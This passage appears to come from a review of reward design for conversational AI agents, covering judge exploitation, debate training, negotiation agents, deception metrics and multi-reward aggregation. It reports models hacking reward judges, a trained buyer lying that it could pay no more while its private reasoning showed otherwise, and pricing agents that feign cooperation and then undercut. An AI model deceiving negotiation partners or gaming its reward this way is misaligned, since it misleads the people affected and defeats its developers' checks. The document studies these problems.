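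Baldo and colleagues had more success by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the agent's replies with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the judge seems to reward. It can add one new penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

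A penalty comes off the list when the agent stops triggering it. Penalties can target something that is a problem only when most replies do it, such as opening with "Okay".

| Counselling agent | Best MindEval score | Average in the last 50 steps | Judge's score in the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Judge and penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

The agent trained with penalties received a lower score from the judge but a higher score on the benchmark. Even its average late in training beat the best version of the agent without penalties, so the penalties helped more than early stopping could have. Some habits persisted at a low rate, and each reply still triggered almost two of the listed criteria on average, compared with more than four without penalties. The method depends on a language model recognising the bad habit. It would probably have caught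 the refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, since they appeared in every reply, but it could miss a bias that both models share.

### Adding a critic

Debate training gives the judge an opponent's argument to read alongside the agent's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests it on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) One model writes a solution as the solver, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. After training, the developer uses only the solver.

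| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the correct answers. That two-point gain is modest, and the critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Accuracy stayed close to its best with a critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

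The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial when the solver trained without a critic. A developer could monitor for such a change with almost no effort.

Training a critic creates a second agent that can exploit the judge. In early experiments the critic won on nearly every problem by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. In a blog post about the same experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that still wrote in capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They accept some dishonesty from the critic because nobody will use it after training. However, a word limit could also exclude a valid objection that takes longer to explain.

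Debate is also slower to train, because only half of each batch trained the solver and the learning rate had to be four times lower to keep training stable. Simpler alternatives did worse. Agents exploited the judge faster when it compared two solutions, and a critic that didn't train along with the solver was no better than having no critic. Adding a round in which the solver answers the critic helped only when the judge was especially weak.

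Nobody has yet shown that these results hold for negotiation or emotional support. In the bicycle sale, a critic could help by pointing to the message in which the buyer agreed to pay $170, and the judge could check that price against the $160 limit. No single message shows whether a person felt comforted, so the judge would have to choose between two persuasive arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by replacing correct answers with the judgments of a stronger judge that is kept out of training. Since GPT-4.1 preferred the output of an agent that refused to write essays, such a study would also need some human ratings.

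## What agents learn from an accurate but narrow outcome score

A scorer can identify every outcome correctly and still train an agent to behave in ways its user would object to. Suppose the bicycle buyer, whose limit is $160, tells the seller "130 is all I have" and gets the bicycle for $130. The reward depends only on the price, so this buyer correctly receives 0.5, the same as a buyer who pays $130 without lying.

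Training can still favor the false claim. Suppose two honest negotiations end at $130 and two with the false claim end at $115. The honest ones each get a reward of 0.5 and a GRPO advantage of −1, while the others get 0.75 and +1. If the claim had no effect on the price, training would not favor it. So how such a score affects an agent's honesty depends largely on whether its training partner responds to false claims as if they were true.

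### How a buyer learned to bargain

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to negotiate prices for Amazon products, and their results show in detail what an agent can learn from an outcome score. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a copy without this training played the seller. They trained the buyer for 60 steps on 802 products and tested it on 128 others.

| Measure | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning |
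|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Deal rate | 73.4% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Share of the gap won per deal | 0.239 | 0.839 | 0.438 |
| Offers above budget | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

The buyer closed more deals than before, but lower prices contributed far more to its reward. At its new share of the gap, it would pay about $110 for the bicycle, leaving the seller only $10 above cost.

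The untrained buyer opened with offers close to its budget. During the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower, and it almost stopped exceeding the budget. Between steps 12 and 20 its offers became so low that sellers kept refusing them. The deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run, and the reward stalled because a few excellent deals couldn't make up for the many negotiations that scored zero for ending without a deal. From step 20 to step 30 the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. After step 30 the opening offers fell again, but the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

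Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, but the evidence is weak because they didn't measure how persuasive the messages were. The buyer may instead have learned how low this particular seller would go and how quickly to concede. Replacing the buyer's sentences with neutral ones, while keeping the same sequence of offers, would help separate the two explanations.

The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, a stronger seller that it had not faced in training. Its average reward was 0.408, more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer, although it reached a deal less often (75.0% of the time, compared with 91.4%). The paper also gives 0.408 as the trained buyer's share of the gap per deal, but that share must be closer to 0.54, because a quarter of its negotiations earned nothing. The trained buyer's reward was about half of what it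 got from the weaker seller, but GPT-5.4's reward fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the trained buyer's advantage doesn't seem to depend on one seller that is easy to exploit.

### What the buyer said about its limit

Liu and colleagues print one negotiation by the trained buyer and one by the untrained buyer. In both, the buyer had a budget of $56 for the $70 cologne. The untrained buyer offered $50, then $56, and truthfully told the seller that this was its maximum. It paid its entire budget.

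The trained buyer opened at $10, saying it was "really tight on budget". It raised its offer to $25 and then to $30, adding, "I can go no higher." This was false, since its budget was $56. In its private reasoning just before that message, the buyer noted that even $35 was within budget and called $30 a "strong pressure point". The seller took the claim at face value in its own private reasoning, noting that the buyer had capped its offer, and accepted.

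These tactics may not come from training. The opening line closely follows an example in the buyer's instructions, which also cites a tight budget and offers $10. The seller, which had no negotiation training, said it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. Liu and colleagues didn't count false claims before and after training, so it isn't known whether the reward made them more common. These claims would be easy to count because the software stores both private limits, and a program could compare them with what each side says.

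### One seller and three buyers

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, trained the seller instead of the buyer. The seller could send its three buyers seven private messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained buyer from the first study, so they were harder to exploit than an untrained model.

The seller's reward rose from −0.151 to 0.580 and its deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning earned a reward of 0.123. The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals at almost any profitable price. It started to hold out for high prices and look for the buyer with the most money only after step 30. By the end, 99.5% of its deals were with that buyer, up from 57.1%.

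The seller may have found a simple way to identify the richest buyer. In every training negotiation, exactly one buyer could afford the list price, so a seller that kept demanding it could see who could keep raising their bids. In a test with five buyers whose budgets were drawn at random, only 70.7% of the seller's deals were with the richest buyer. It still earned more than GPT-5.1 (0.540 to 0.400), although it closed only 70.7% of its negotiations and GPT-5.1 closed 95.1%.

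The seller's claims about its limit were no more reliable than the buyer's. When selling the stroller accessory, listed at $34.99, it told two buyers that it couldn't go below the list price, although its cost was $18.75. It then sold to the second buyer for $32.50, earning a reward of 0.85. The third buyer could have paid up to $25.83, well above cost, but the seller never offered a price that buyer could afford. The score has no term for that buyer's interest, and a seller with only one item may not owe them anything.

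### Partners that give in too easily

A simulated partner can also give in to arguments that no person would accept. *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) collected 41 negotiations in which visitors to a public event haggled with GPT-3.5 over a used car. The model was instructed to negotiate hard and told that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000, but no software enforced a minimum price.

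The average agreed price was about $21,700. About 10% of the visitors paid less than $10,000, and one got the car for nothing. Some invented defects such as rust and torn seats, and the seller lowered its price each time. Pasting the same complaint about a missing airbag twice lowered the price from $3,000 to $2,000. One buyer told the seller that it was a kind-hearted pirate who had to give the car away to prevent a nuclear explosion, which also worked. Another asked the seller to deduct the value of the tires from an already tiny price, and the seller ended up owing $379.17.

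GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, but these visitors took only about eight minutes per negotiation. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had more than 30,000 negotiations (60 steps of 512) in which to find a weakness in the seller. Without a minimum price, training would have strongly rewarded exploiting such a weakness, because a buyer that tricked the seller into giving the bicycle away would get the maximum reward of 1 every time.

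This is why the software blocks seller offers below cost. The block keeps impossible bargains out of the training data, but a seller that lowers its price whenever the agent invents a complaint will still go down to $100 for the bicycle, which also earns a reward of 1. The agent can therefore learn to invent complaints without breaking the rule. Training against several partners, including some that check claims or walk away, would reduce the reward for inventing complaints.

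### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Liu and colleagues tested their negotiators only against language models. The customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues suggests what such tests can miss, although its tasks didn't involve bargaining. When GPT-4o simulated the customers, about 49% of its messages contained polite wording, compared with 15% of messages from people doing the same tasks. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-4o also changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely to complain about the agent.

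An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice with impatience or refusal, and it rarely loses reward for behavior that would annoy a person. This matters more in a negotiation, where people often walk away from a partner who keeps pushing, as they did with the agents in *Deal or No Deal?*

Making a simulator more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues combined behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Models finetuned to imitate users did worse than most general models. The researchers also rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller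 set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions.

People role-playing a customer may also behave differently from people spending their own money. A seller who really needs $130 might react much more strongly if they discovered that the buyer had lied about having no more money.

### Measuring how far the listener was misled

A developer who wants to know whether an agent deceives people first needs a way to measure deception. Counting false statements is one option, but it misses true statements that create a false impression. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure the listener's beliefs instead. They call the result belief misalignment:

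belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

The distance is the sum, over a list of facts, of the differences between what the listener believes and what is true. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation. Suppose the bicycle buyer sends the seller two messages. In one it falsely says $130 is all the money it has, and in the other it truthfully promises to collect the bicycle today. The table gives made-up values for the seller's beliefs, where 1 means the seller is certain the statement is true and 0 means the seller is certain it is false.

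| Fact (both true) | Belief before | Belief after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer can pay more than $130 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The buyer will collect today | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the first fact alone, belief misalignment is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2. With both facts it is 0, because the true promise cancels out the lie. The score therefore depends heavily on which facts are included, and an agent could offset a profitable lie by volunteering harmless truths.

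Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment on four tasks: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents dividing items as in *Deal or No Deal?* Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of these conversations. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. The next best measure, which records how much the listener's beliefs change in any direction, reached 0.738. With so few conversations, the gap between the top two measures could be due to chance.

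Models misled listeners without any instruction or reward for doing so. On the house task, where scores run from 0 to 1, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67. On the nutrition task, the base version scored higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that instruction training can increase deception when it helps with the task. When they told a large Llama model to be truthful, it still scored 0.75 on the house task.

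### Does training for the outcome cause deception?

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to play the house seller, using different rewards. They trained two of the agents in the table with KTO, which learns from examples marked good or bad, and the last with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| House seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
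|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training against belief misalignment with PPO cut it from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 to 0.11, but task reward also fell from 0.53 to 0.40. The agent trained only for the task also scored 0.40, so the loss may come from the training set-up rather than from the penalty on misalignment. Imitating filtered conversations halved misalignment compared with the instruction-tuned model and barely lowered task reward. A language model estimated the beliefs in both training and testing, so some of the PPO agent's improvement could also come from exploiting that model's errors, as agents do with other judges.

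The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding only the outcome makes an agent deceptive. The agent trained for the task alone scored 0.44, between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, but this doesn't establish that such training is safe, because the agent got worse at persuading buyers to view the house. A fair test needs an agent that succeeds at its task, as the negotiators trained by Liu and colleagues did.

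In another experiment, the successful agent did deceive its partner. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a pricing game against a fixed copy of itself. Two companies talk and then set their prices over several rounds, and the cheaper company gets all the customers. The most successful agent learned to argue for high prices and then undercut its partner. Its earnings rose from −0.12 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no profit and 1 means a monopoly's full profit.

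That is less than the 0.5 each company could earn by keeping prices high together, so deception was profitable only because the partner kept believing it or wouldn't cooperate reliably. Besides profit, the reward included a bonus for leading the partner into choices the agent could exploit, and a smaller one for natural language. Persuading the other company to raise its price earned the first bonus, and undercutting it then earned the profit. These bonuses make the result weaker evidence about outcome rewards, though it shows how easily a small model learns to say one thing and do another when the reward favors it.

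### Hard bargaining or a missing term

The trained buyer may be doing what its user wants. People expect negotiators to open low, hide their limits and call several offers their best. The cologne seller was bluffing too, and it sold for $6.76 more than its cost. In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues argue that a firm needs an agent that protects its profit, and that ordinary language models' agreeableness is a liability. By this argument, an untrained buyer that announces its maximum budget fails its user, and the reward corrects that failure.

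The price formula arguably lacks a term, because users care about more than the price of a single deal. A person might be happy for an agent to refuse to pay more than $30 but not for it to lie. A shop that buys from the same supplier every month could lose more from a damaged relationship than it gains on one order. The formula also counts the partner's loss as the agent's gain, since every dollar the buyer saves comes out of the seller's share. At a given price, the score is the same whether the seller was satisfied with a small profit or accepted it because of a false claim.

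A test with a desperate seller shows how much the two readings differ. When Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to beg for a higher price, the trained buyer still earned 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4. They describe the other models' concessions as "artificial empathy", a weakness that costs the buyer money. That description fits a seller who is only acting, but the buyer sees only the text, and a seller in real financial trouble might write the same thing. Some users would want their agent to pay a little more in that case, but the reward provides no incentive to do so.

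The disagreement would matter less if a buyer could do nearly as well without lying. A buyer can open at $10, reject $35 and stop at $30 without claiming that it has no more money. If most of the trained buyer's gains come from low opening offers and patience, as they may, forbidding false claims would reduce those gains only slightly. The reduction would be larger if the seller gives in mainly because of the false claims. Liu and colleagues didn't train a buyer under that restriction, so their results don't show how much it would reduce the gains.

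## Combining several scorers in one reward

A price formula can't penalise a lie or a rude message, but a developer can score honesty or courtesy separately and combine those scores with the price score. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. A product multiplies the scores together. A gate runs a fixed check first and counts the other scores only if the check passes; otherwise the reward is 0.

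### A pleasant failure and a curt success

Suppose a price formula and a prompted judge of courtesy each score four bicycle negotiations from 0 to 1. In the table, the sum weights both scores by 0.5. The gate uses the same sum, but only if the buyer makes a purchase within their limit.

| Negotiation | Price score | Courtesy score | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, no sale | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
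| Curt, $130 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Pleasant, $130 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Rude, $100 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The pleasant failure scores higher than the curt purchase under the sum. If these four negotiations form a GRPO group, the curt purchase gets an advantage of −0.99 and the failure −0.55, so training discourages buying the bicycle curtly more than failing to buy it. A price weight above about 0.55 would reverse that order. But a rude purchase at $154, with a price score of 0.1 and a courtesy score of 0, outscores the pleasant failure only if the price weight is above 0.9, where courtesy has little effect on the reward.

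Multiplying the scores results in zero reward for the buyer who fails to get the bicycle, but also for the rude buyer who gets it for $100, although many users would prefer that outcome to no bicycle. Multiplying two negative scores also produces a positive reward, since −1 for overspending times −1 for rudeness is +1.

Multiplying many yes-or-no checks makes rewards rare. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with τ²-Bench's reward, which multiplies up to five such checks and gives no partial credit. If an agent passes each of four independent checks 70% of the time, it passes all four in only 24% of conversations.

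The gate rejects the failure and still distinguishes between the purchases. However, any error in the check overrides everything else. A program that doesn't recognise "All right" as an acceptance would give 0 to the best conversation in the table.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared adding two scores with multiplying them on two programming tasks. One score came from a correctness check and the other from a discriminator, a second model that could easily spot solutions that cheated the check. In a number puzzle where cheating was easy to learn, it still received some reward when the scores were added but none when they were multiplied, and multiplying discouraged it. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

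### What a gate should check

A gate can require success or only forbid certain violations. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains a tutoring agent, uses a gate against violations. If a program finds a critical violation in the saved records, the reward is 0 and the software skips the judge, which also saves money. Otherwise

reward = 0.35 × tool effects + 0.35 × order of steps + 0.30 × judge's score

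An agent that broke no rules but achieved nothing could therefore still receive up to 0.30 from the judge. *ToolTurns* applies its gate separately to each of the three requests in a conversation, so one failed check removes a third of the score instead of all of it.

Reducing the weight of a secondary goal is a less reliable way to set priorities. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. With equal weights, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2%. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage point.

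Giving the length reward only to correct answers brought accuracy back up to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

### Scores on different scales

Adding scores can also give some scorers more weight than the developer intended. Suppose the judge in the bicycle example scores courtesy from 0 to 10 and the developer adds the price score directly. The last column shows the advantages when the software normalises each score within the group (subtracts the group's mean for that score and divides by the standard deviation) before adding.

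| Outcome | Price score | Courtesy score | Advantage from the raw sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 9 | +1.62 | +0.19 |
| $130 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| $130 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.65 | −0.53 |
| $100 | 1 | 4 | −0.97 | +0.35 |

The raw sum ranks the negotiations by courtesy and gives the one with the best price the lowest advantage. Dividing the judge's scores by 10 would put both scores on the same scale, but the price score would then have about 3.6 times the variance of the judge's and would dominate instead. Each score's influence depends on how much it varies within the group, not on its possible range.

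Normalising each score separately removes this accidental weighting, but the failed negotiation still has a positive advantage because courtesy and price now count equally. A developer who cares more about the sale needs to gate the reward on it or give it a larger weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how much each score influences training. For uncorrelated scores and large groups,

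correlation between a score and the advantage = score's standard deviation ÷ total's standard deviation

If the price and courtesy scores were uncorrelated, their standard deviations in the table (0.35 and 1.87) would give them correlations of 0.19 and 0.98 with the advantage. Normalising each score separately makes both correlations 0.71.

In their translation experiment, they trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model produced an English sentence instead of a Japanese one, and it scored 0.99 for readability. A judge not used in training preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a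 model trained with each score normalised separately.

Separate normalisation also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose an agent makes two attempts and each can pass two yes-or-no checks. If one attempt passes neither check, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other passes one or both. Normalising each check first makes the advantages twice as large when the better attempt passes both. In the maths experiment, combining this method with the gate on length raised accuracy to 57.7% and reduced overlong answers to 12.3%. When Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA instead just left out the division by the standard deviation on a tool-use task, the agent never learned the required format.

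Overlapping scores cause another problem that normalisation doesn't solve. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated scores strengthen each other's influence on the total. A developer who adds separate scores for warmth, politeness and empathy may in effect be counting one quality three times.

### REPO in hotel price negotiations

The most complete example from a working business is REPO, a training method from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel-booking company. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. REPO's reward combines three scorers.

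A reward model, trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, provides the main score. It favors replies that resemble those of good salespeople, such as acknowledging a manager's worry before making a new offer. A prompted judge checks persuasion and procedure by starting at 0 and deducting points:

- 5 for ignoring a manager's anger or using internal terms such as "work-order"
- 20 for accepting a price above the permitted maximum or offering to contact a colleague
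- 30 for treating silence as agreement, or for continuing to bargain after the manager has said "OK"

Programmed checks, mostly text patterns, detect broken formatting, mixed languages, repeated phrases and leaked reasoning. The paper also lists checking numbers as one of their tasks, but its detailed breakdown lists price checks under the reward model and the judge instead.

The software adds the judge's score to that of the programmed checks and limits the total, E, to between −100 and 100. If M is the reward model's score, then

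reward = M × (1 + E ÷ 100) when M is positive, and M × (1 − E ÷ 100) when M is negative

With E at −30, a reply that scores 2 earns 1.4, and one that scores −2 earns −2.6. The rule multiplies the main score by a bounded factor, so the judge and the checks can at most double the score or cancel it, and they never change its sign. This keeps training stable. Unlike a gate, however, the rule lets good phrasing make up for a serious mistake. A reply that treats silence as agreement but scores 2 with the reward model still earns more than a flawless reply that scores 1.

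Three experts agreed on ratings for 30 real conversations and on whether each agent fixed 45 known failures. The table also includes DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

| Training | Average rating (1 to 5) | Conversations with an excellent reply | Failures fixed | Fixed with no remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 13% | – | – |
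| PPO | 3.33 | 10% | 87% | 33% |
| DPO | 3.80 | 33% | 93% | 40% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43% | 71% | 44% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 67% | 93% | 76% |

REPO's lead over GRPO in excellent replies is seven conversations out of 30. Its lead in clean fixes is stronger evidence, with 34 of the 45 failures fixed against GRPO's 20. However, Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version without the judge or one without the programmed checks, so these results don't show what either contributed. REPO also differs from GRPO in its training algorithm. PPO's algorithm is closer to REPO's, but the PPO agent ended up worse than the untrained model, which suggests that the run went badly and makes it a weak baseline.

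Fliggy then tested the agent on real hotels. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues compare it with the company's existing intent-driven system in a trial on 9,653 customer conversations. Systems of this older kind typically classify each message and select a scripted reply. The agent raised the share of hotels that responded after the opening message from 46.7% to 58.9%, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement from 19.3% to 25.3%. The company considers the latter rate comparable to that of its human staff. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

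The new system worked better than the old one in the trial, but it also switched to a large language model, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the combined reward. An agent trained on the reward model alone might have achieved much of it. Fliggy didn't test one on customers because none of its other trained agents met its stability and compliance requirements. Their failure to meet those requirements is some evidence for the combined reward, though Fliggy was judging its own systems. The two measures also don't show how much prices fell or whether managers were willing to take the next call.

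### SocialRL and weights that change during the conversation

REPO uses the same formula throughout a call, whereas *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights as a conversation develops. After each of the agent's messages, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal or attention to the other person's feelings. The score for each quality is the share of its criteria that the message meets. The same model decides whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage and sets the weights to match, giving more weight to rapport early and to the goal in the middle. The reward for each message is 0.3 times its weighted score, and the outcome reward is added for the last message.

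Removing parts of the reward had these effects on a 7-billion-parameter agent tested with GPT-5.5 as its partner. The relationship score runs from −1 to 1.

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| No rewards for single messages | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without progress towards the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without choice of tactics | 56.1% | 0.479 |
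| Without attention to feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without consistency of character | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Without coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Without quality of the single message | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| GRPO instead of PPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |
| Untrained | 52.5% | 0.458 |

The rewards for single messages account for nearly all of the improvement, since training on the outcome reward alone barely beat no training. Most of the gain in goal achievement came from the two qualities most closely related to the goal. The changing weights added 2.4 points over the best constant weights, or about six of the 259 test scenarios, so that benefit is less certain. The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as including the message rewards.

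Three people checked the scores on 100 conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the message scores and at 0.93 with the judge's verdicts on goals.

Adding a reward to every message also favors longer conversations. Suppose each message has a weighted score of 0.8 and a success adds an outcome reward of 1. With SocialRL's 5% discount per turn, a success after ten turns earns about 2.6 and a failure that lasts 20 turns earns about 3.1. The higher success rates suggest that this incentive didn't dominate training, perhaps because a stalled conversation scores poorly on progress. Averaging the message scores instead of adding them would remove the incentive.

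### Whether more terms reduce reward hacking

An agent that must satisfy several scorers at once should find it harder to exploit any one of them. *SOTOPIA-RL* makes this part of its argument for using several dimensions, and Fliggy adds a rule or a deduction for the same reason whenever it notices a new failure. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, points out that every added component also gives the agent something new to exploit.

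Adding terms to a reward can do harm even when each one is accurate. Suppose pressing the seller turns a failed negotiation into a sale 20% of the time, which is worth 1 point, but always lowers the courtesy score by 0.3 points. Under an equally weighted sum, pressing lowers the reward by 0.1 points on average, so the agent learns to stop trying for a sale. If courtesy counts only after a sale, pressing raises the average reward, because the agent scores zero without a sale.

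Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a simplified form of GRPO ends up favoring the secondary reward when that reward can be earned more reliably. In their experiments, a small model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity rewards solved 22% of problems within four attempts. With their method for protecting the main reward, the model solved 58%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the total reward rises because format and length scores reach their maximum while accuracy falls. These experiments used maths and code, but the same problem could arise in sales dialogue, where a reward for courtesy is probably easier to earn than a reward for making a sale.

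How a new term enters the reward therefore matters more than the number of terms. When terms are summed, each one gives the agent another way to earn points without reaching the goal. In the house-selling experiment, for example, an agent could reduce the deception penalty by persuading less. A new check used as a gate gives the agent no new way to earn points because it can only take reward away, but its false negatives still lower the reward for good conversations.

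Extra terms also add less protection if one language model scores them all, because a phrase it overrates could raise every score at once. Multiplying the scores would not prevent this. A database check or a price parser is a better addition to a judge because the phrase would not affect it.
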